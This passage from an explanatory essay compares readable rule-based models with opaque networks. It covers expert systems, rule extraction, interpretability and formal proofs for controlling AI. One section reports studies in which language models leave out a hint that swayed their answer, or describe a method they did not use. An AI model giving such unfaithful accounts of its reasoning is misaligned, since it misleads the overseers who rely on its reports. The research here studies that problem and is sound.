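| All patients | 13 of 200 (6.5%) | 110 of 800 (13.8%) |

Patients with asthma die more often under either treatment, but less often overall because nearly all of them get intensive care. Without a predicate for treatment, the learner can use only the overall death rates in the bottom row, so asthma becomes a proxy for intensive care.

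With such a predicate, it could return this clause instead:

```
lower_risk(X) ← intensive_care(X)
```

This would describe the records better, although it would not prove that intensive care saved the patients. A hospital also couldn't use it to decide whom to admit, because nobody has chosen the treatment yet at that point.

Predicate invention cannot supply the missing information. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, list a fixed vocabulary among the limits of the learners that preceded ILP, and describe how ILP systems began to extend it. One early operation looks for clauses that share some conditions and gives a new name to the rest:

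```
before:  high_risk(X) ← pneumonia(X), over_80(X)
         high_risk(X) ← pneumonia(X), kidney_failure(X)

after:   high_risk(X) ← pneumonia(X), pred1(X)
         pred1(X) ← over_80(X)
         pred1(X) ← kidney_failure(X)
```

The new program gives the same answers about risk. Recursive invented predicates can express more, but they too depend entirely on the recorded facts. If two patients have identical records apart from their names, every invented predicate gives the same result for both, even if only one went to intensive care.

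Neural networks have the same problem when they learn from the same table of facts. They have an advantage when the raw data, such as a doctor's notes, contain the missing information. A network trained on the notes may learn to use a mention of intensive care without anyone defining a predicate for it, while a rule learner can use that mention only after a person or another program has turned it into a fact.

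### Large rule bases

The best evidence about large sets of rules comes from expert systems, whose rules people mostly wrote by hand. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. William Clancey later tried to teach medical students with these rules and found that the rules omitted much of what the students needed, as he described in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983).

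One of his examples is a rule against giving tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under eight. In the notation used here, it would be:

```
avoid_tetracycline(X) ← age(X,A), A < 8
```

MYCIN's rule against prescribing tetracycline to young children leaves out the reason, which is that the drug binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule without this information, but a doctor needs it to judge when to break the rule, for instance if a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work. A learner that found the same rule in prescription records would leave out the reason too.

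Clancey also found that the order of a rule's conditions encoded unstated knowledge. One rule about meningitis checked that the patient was an adult before checking for alcoholism. MYCIN prompted its user for missing facts as it worked through a rule, so this order prevented questions about whether a small child was an alcoholic. The rule didn't show whether age was included for this purpose or for a medical reason. Since the order has no logical meaning, a reader who knows only the logic would have no reason to look for knowledge in it.

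XCON, which John McDermott first developed for the Digital Equipment Corporation in the late 1970s, chose and arranged the parts for customers' computer orders. According to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987), it grew to 6,200 rules in seven years, and about half of them changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it became harder and harder to change.

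XCON's rules were actions that altered a shared description of the computer, so one rule could prevent another from applying. Consider two much simpler rules of this kind:

```
Rule A: if a disk controller needs a slot and slot 5 is free, put it in slot 5
Rule B: if a power regulator needs a slot and slot 5 is free, put it in slot 5
```

Both rules are reasonable, but if both parts are waiting, whichever rule runs first fills the slot. If the regulator fits only in slot 5, a developer can add "and no regulator is waiting" to rule A. That works, but the rule for disk controllers now contains a condition about regulators, and anyone who later changes the regulators has to know about that condition. With 6,200 rules, about 19 million pairs could interact this way, although most of them concern unrelated parts.

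Digital responded by rewriting XCON in a new language, RIME, which made the order and purpose of the steps more explicit. Because Digital kept introducing new products, even good rules would have needed frequent changes, and a neural network would have needed frequent retraining.

ILP programs without negation are easier to maintain in one respect, because their clauses can only add conclusions, so the conflict over slot 5 cannot arise. But most ILP programs are far smaller than XCON, so nobody has much experience of maintaining learned rules on that scale.

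### The dispute over accuracy

These gaps would matter less if rules were at least as accurate as opaque models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that they often are, and calls it a myth that accuracy always requires giving up interpretability. She finds that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on well-prepared structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests.

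Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences, plus a default prediction, predicted new arrests in Florida about as accurately as COMPAS. Even the terms in this short list can mislead, because the records show who was arrested and not who committed a crime.

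Rudin expects such results because, when many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible for predicting reoffending, where even complicated models are wrong about a third of the time. It is less convincing for tasks on which the best models make few mistakes, since fewer models can match them. Rudin acknowledges that finding the simple model may also take a lot of computation.

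In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that careful testing of a model's accuracy can matter more than an explanation of how it works, since doctors have long used effective drugs without knowing how they work. The asthma rule counts against this argument because it would have passed such tests. The argument is stronger when a trial tests the decisions people make with the model, as drug trials test treatments.

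*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) disputes the assumption, shared by both sides, that some types of model are naturally easier to understand. In two public policy tasks, people understood opaque models with explanations about as well as they did supposedly interpretable ones.

Recent comparisons partly support Rudin. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested seven types of additive model against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. An additive model, like the later pneumonia model, adds up a separate curve for each feature. People can read these curves, but they are not clauses, so the result does not show that rules would perform as well.

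Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) found that ensembles of decision trees usually beat neural networks on medium-sized tables of data. Each path through a tree is a readable rule, but an ensemble adds up the results of hundreds of trees, so a single answer may depend on thousands of rules. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) reported that TabPFN, a neural network trained on millions of artificial datasets, clearly outperformed tuned tree ensembles on tables of up to 10,000 rows. This result gives less reason to expect simple models to match the best opaque ones, even on structured data.

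Part of the difficulty for rules is geometric. Zhang and colleagues note that logic is an awkward way to express complicated boundaries between classes. Even a straight boundary can be a problem. Suppose that two measurements, x and y, both lie between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" when x + y > 1. If each condition can compare only one measurement with a fixed number, the rules cover the region with rectangles:

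```
yes ← x > 0.1, y > 0.9
yes ← x > 0.2, y > 0.8
...
yes ← x > 0.9, y > 0.1
```

These nine rules never give a wrong "yes", but they miss small triangles along the boundary that together cover 5% of the square. Reducing this to 0.5% takes 99 such rules. A network can represent the line exactly with three numbers, and a rule learner can do so with one clause if its background knowledge includes addition. Rules are therefore more competitive when somebody has supplied the right predicates.

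No learner that returns only rules is competitive with neural networks on photographs, speech or open-ended language. A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and moving the digit one pixel to the left changes many of the pixel values without changing which digit it is. Language poses a similar problem because people can phrase one request in many ways, and its meaning may depend on what they said earlier. Rudin's own answer for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of its training images, such as a bird's head with the heads of known species. The user can see the matching parts, but the network's weights still determine what counts as similar.

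## Getting rules out of an opaque model

Neural networks learn many tasks that rule learners cannot, so researchers have tried to extract readable programs from trained networks. People can test and repair an extracted program like any other if it replaces the network. If the network stays in use, the program only describes it, and findings about the program apply to the network only where the two give the same answers.

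Fidelity is the share of cases in which the extracted description and the network agree. If a description has 99% fidelity and the network handles a million hospital cases, the two disagree on 10,000 of them. A proof that the description never sends home a patient who needs intensive care would not cover what the network does in those 10,000 cases. If the network makes a dangerous mistake in one case out of 200, all 5,000 mistakes could be among the disagreements, and the description would show none of them.

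A high fidelity score also takes a lot of testing to establish. If the true disagreement rate is 1%, the chance of finding no disagreement in 300 random cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding no disagreement in 300 cases therefore supports a claim of roughly 99% fidelity, and a claim of 99.99% needs about 30,000 cases.

The fidelity score applies only to the kind of cases in the sample. The two-edge program for connectedness agrees with the small network from the first section on all six labelled pairs, so its fidelity on them is 100%. But their answers differ after an edge is deleted, because only the program uses the edges. The program matched the network's answers on the six pairs without describing how the network reached them.

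### Fitting a tree to a network's answers

The simplest way to describe the network is to train a readable model on the labels it produces. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) does this with TREPAN, an algorithm that produces a decision tree. Ordinary tree learners run short of data because each question in the tree splits the examples into smaller groups. TREPAN can generate new cases that satisfy all the conditions leading to a given point in the tree and have the network label them. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question.

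To invent a case, TREPAN draws a value for each feature separately, following how often the values occur in the training data. Some of its cases may therefore combine features that never occur together in practice. It decides where to extend the tree by computing, for each node n,

```
priority(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))
```

where reach(n) is the share of cases that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A node that 40% of cases reach with 90% fidelity has priority 0.04. One that 5% of cases reach with 50% fidelity has priority 0.025 and has to wait. Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 questions to keep them readable, so behaviour that affects few cases is likely to be left out.

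They tested TREPAN on four tasks, each with two possible answers. The last column below follows from their figures but is not in their paper. With only two answers, the tree and the network disagree when exactly one of them is wrong and agree otherwise, so the share of cases that both get wrong is half of (network error + tree error − disagreement).

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Network's mistakes that the tree repeats |
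|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 90% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 40% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 58% |
| Party from voting record | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 83% |

Promoters are the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. A biologist who used the tree extracted from the promoter network to find the network's mistakes would miss 60% of them. About 70% of the tree's mistakes would be ones the network doesn't make. Craven and Shavlik call the trees close approximations, which is fair for the overall answers but much less so for finding errors.

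The trees look better as replacements. They were 1.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the networks. They were more accurate than the trees that C4.5, a standard learner, built directly from the same data, though on promoters the difference was not statistically significant. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions, compared with 155 for C4.5's. A laboratory that uses the tree instead of the network, as users of VIPER do, can measure the tree's accuracy and ignore its fidelity to the network.

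Many later methods explain one decision at a time. They run the network on slightly altered copies of the case and fit a simple rule or formula to its answers. The result may be accurate near that case but useless elsewhere. Rudin objects to this whole approach because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary, and any other explanation is wrong somewhere.

### Reading code out of the weights

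A tree fitted to a network's answers may reach them differently than the network does. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies the computation inside the network. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that automates this for small networks and converts what they have learned into Python code.

MIPS works on recurrent networks. These read a list one item at a time and carry a set of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. For the task of adding two binary numbers, MIPS proceeds as follows:

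1. It searches for the smallest network that gets every test example right.
2. It rewrites the weights in a simpler form that gives the same answers, and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It collects about 10,000 hidden states and finds that they form four tight clusters. Four possibilities amount to two bits, so the network's memory holds two bits.
4. It tabulates how these bits change with each input and looks for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table.

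For addition, the formulas are:

```
output    = carry XOR x XOR y
new carry = 1 if carry + x + y > 1, otherwise 0
```

Here x and y are the next digits of the two numbers, and XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. To add 11 and 01 (3 and 1), the program starts on the right with 1 and 1, outputs 0 and carries 1. The next digits, 1 and 0, plus the carried 1, also give 0 and carry 1. The last carry becomes the leading digit, so the result is 100, or 4. This is the carrying method children learn, and nobody had given it to the network.

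Michaud and colleagues then used Dafny, a language for verifying programs, to prove that the code adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof doesn't cover the network, whose hidden states lie near the four cluster centres but not exactly on them. On numbers much longer than those tested, these small deviations could add up and produce a wrong digit.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, meaning that the program it extracted made no errors. The language model GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 from examples. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved 19. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it shows little about how MIPS would compare with current language models. Michaud and colleagues had also excluded every task on which their networks were not perfectly accurate, so 32 out of 62 is the success rate on networks that already worked.

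Some failures came from noise, since a few wrong entries in the table are enough to prevent MIPS from finding a formula, even when a person could guess it. Other networks, such as those that tracked the most frequent number in a list, seem to store continuous quantities, which do not form clusters. Correct code can also be unreadable. Without the simplification step, the program for adding the last five numbers in a list had variables that started at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0. With simplification, it stored the last five numbers and added them.

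These networks were tiny. The largest hidden state had 81 numbers, and 16 of the tasks needed only one. Work on large models has so far produced more limited results. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at particular answers. They built a substitute for parts of the model from components they could label, then mapped which components influenced an answer. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the total while another computed its last digit. They report that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each map only partly describes how the model reached one answer, and it cannot be run in place of the model.

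*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still lists mechanistic interpretability as a research area, along with formal verification and methods for synthesising programs that people can verify.

### Programs that a language model writes

A language model can also write a program that is then used in its place. In a code world model, the program simulates an environment, such as a board game. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts this with having a language model predict each step. With code, the same move in the same position always has the same result, and people can inspect and replay the simulation without the language model.

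Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of a game and records of five games. The model wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, update the position and detect the end of the game. The system turned every recorded move into a test, returned any error messages to the language model, and repeated this until the code passed all the tests or the model reached its call limit. A conventional search algorithm then chose each move by running 1,000 simulations in the finished program.

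The experiments covered ten games, including four invented so that Gemini could not have seen code for them. In nine of the games, the search algorithm using the written program matched or beat Gemini choosing its own moves. In the five games without hidden information, the programs were correct, and the algorithm played about as well with them as with the true rules.

The hardest game was gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still predicted fewer than 80% of new moves correctly. It did at least as well as Gemini, but mainly because Gemini played very badly and often forfeited. The developers could at least tell from failed tests that this program was flawed. In a harder version of the experiment, the system never saw the hidden information, and Gemini had to write code that worked out what might have happened out of sight. For a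 bargaining game, this code passed every test used to refine it, but only 67% of new ones.

Program discovery uses a similar loop to look for better algorithms. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method for that case, from 1969. Anyone can check this result by multiplying out the formulas. The system also wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The developers preferred this rule to a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it.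 This is some of the best practical evidence for readable rules, although a language model proposed the rule and it is written in ordinary code, not logic.

When the written program itself is run, it no longer has to match a network, but it still has to match the world, and a test on recorded cases can miss the same sort of rare exception. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, showed this with a board game that had an extra tiebreak rule. The rule decided only 2.5% of randomly played games but about half of the games between competent players. A program without the rule got a perfect score on its test of random games and was right about at least 98% of the positions that came up in its own planning. But it won 40.4% of its games, while a player with the full rules won 49.5% against an equal opponent.

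The expected damage from such a gap is

```
expected loss = cost of the missing rule × (1 − r)ᴺ
```

where r is the chance that a random game involves the rule and N is the number of games in the test. The second factor is the chance that the test never encounters the rule. Here the cost is 9.1 percentage points. A test of 20 games misses the rule 60% of the time, for an expected loss of 5.5 points. A test of 100 games misses it 8% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.7 points. But if the rule came up in only one random game in 10,000, a test of 100 games would miss it 99% of the time.

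Aguilar Martín left the rule out on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often such gaps occur. The language model translated the rules it had received into code but did not infer the missing one, even when given more examples that included positions where the rule mattered. An ILP system could try to infer it, but would need predicates for counting the pieces and the moves.

Better test cases did help in a second game, which was designed so that a faulty program would pass its test and then lose every time. The program passed a test of 2,000 random games without an error. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of those games with one played by a competent player, the test found four errors and the program failed.

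### When the program only advises

A written program does not always control what a system does. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested an AI agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent wrote a Python model of each game, checked that it reproduced everything seen so far, and used it to plan. A helper program carried out the plans and stopped as soon as the real game differed from the prediction. With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games. But the agent could also send moves directly to the game, so a proof about the Python model would not have covered everything the agent did.

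Rodionov then tested whether the agent needed the program at all, in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026). One version had to keep only written notes about the game, though it could still run short scripts. With GPT-5.5, this version did better than one that only had to maintain a program. A version that also had to simplify its program and check it exactly against the record came first in all four main comparisons, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources.

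GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, completed every public level with notes alone at its highest effort setting, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. The games are older than the model, and Rodionov did not test it on unseen ones. If the result holds more widely, developers will have less reason to require a written program to improve performance. They would have to want the program for the checks it allows and accept the extra cost.

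### A model's own account of its reasons

Users can also ask a language model to explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which takes much less work than extracting a program, but the explanation may not match the computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku used two pathways to add 36 and 59, but when Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done so, its response described the standard method of carrying the one.

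Researchers measure such omissions by adding a misleading hint to a question and selecting the cases where the hint influenced the answer. A faithful account of the answer should mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases from open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before answering.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
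|---|---|
| Thinking and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The hint was missing from the answer in 67% of the cases, and from both the answer and the thinking in about 12%. The study searched for keywords, so it could count the hint as acknowledged even when the model wrote that it had ignored the hint.

Faithfulness scores depend heavily on the method of judging. *Lie to Me* (2026), a similar study, used two automatic judges, which rated 69.7% and 82.6% of the accounts as faithful. The judges differed most on hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with the user. Exact percentages from this research therefore deserve some caution, but neither rating was close to 100%.

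An extracted tree is easier to test than such an account, because anyone can run it on new cases and count how often it agrees with the network. A paragraph of reasons usually makes no definite prediction about other cases, so it can't be checked this way. The model does read its written thinking while producing the answer, but the weights determine how it uses that text, and they can also respond to a hint that the text never mentions. A record made by separate software, such as the proof trees in ABPR, is safer evidence.

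### Code that comes with a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose using neural networks to discover knowledge but not to apply it. They think artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, will be controllable only if mathematical proofs limit what it can do. An AI would first learn to do a task. Then it, or another AI that studied its weights, would turn this knowledge into ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets a formal specification. Computers powerful enough to be dangerous would run only code that came with such a proof.

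Proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, written in only 300 lines of Python. People would need to trust the checker and the specification, but not the AI that wrote the code and the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that converting a trained network to code should not reduce performance, because neural networks get their strength from how well they learn, not from how they run once trained. This is true if a compact program for the task exists and somebody can find it. MIPS, which Tegmark helped to develop the following year, found such programs for about half of its small tasks. For recognising faces or writing essays, nobody knows whether such a program exists. Any network can be written out as code, since running it is only arithmetic, but a program with billions of unexplained constants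 is no easier to verify than the network. Tegmark and Omohundro think that language models are too messy to verify easily, and acknowledge that the AI needed to automate the proofs did not yet exist.

Their case that this is the only safe path rests on a result in logic. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, the property can be violated, and a powerful enough adversary may find out how. The first claim is correct in principle, since checking every state would be a proof. In practice, a device with just 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. That is too many to check, so a system can be safe without anyone being able to prove it.

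Writing the specification is a separate difficulty. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to do it with help from AI. Their example, that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, is fairly easy to state. They postpone harder specifications, such as not driving humanity extinct. A proof is of little use if the specification leaves out what matters, as with the four-variable clause that was provably transitive but still wrong about connectedness.

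Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even a perfect proof would leave the other 80%. It would be harder still to prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless. Dickson argues that somebody would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

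One reader replied that the proposal calls for narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. That would be much easier to specify, although it would not stop somebody from making a new pathogen. Tegmark and Omohundro's paper also contains broader promises, such as biological designs that are provably safe for humans, and Dickson's objection is strong against those. In his reply, Omohundro accepts most of Dickson's specific points but not the conclusion. He expects AI systems to become much better at mathematics over the next decade, but he also expects much more powerful adversaries.

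Recent proposals for using proofs tend to concern the software around an AI. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that coding agents could make formal verification, which used to take a great deal of expert labour, practical at scale. It recommends proving, for example, that an agent can operate only within approved systems. The agent stays opaque, but its access controls are ordinary code, and people can verify the same code that runs. Such a proof would rule out the agent opening a file without permission, but it would not make the agent's advice about a permitted file any more reliable.
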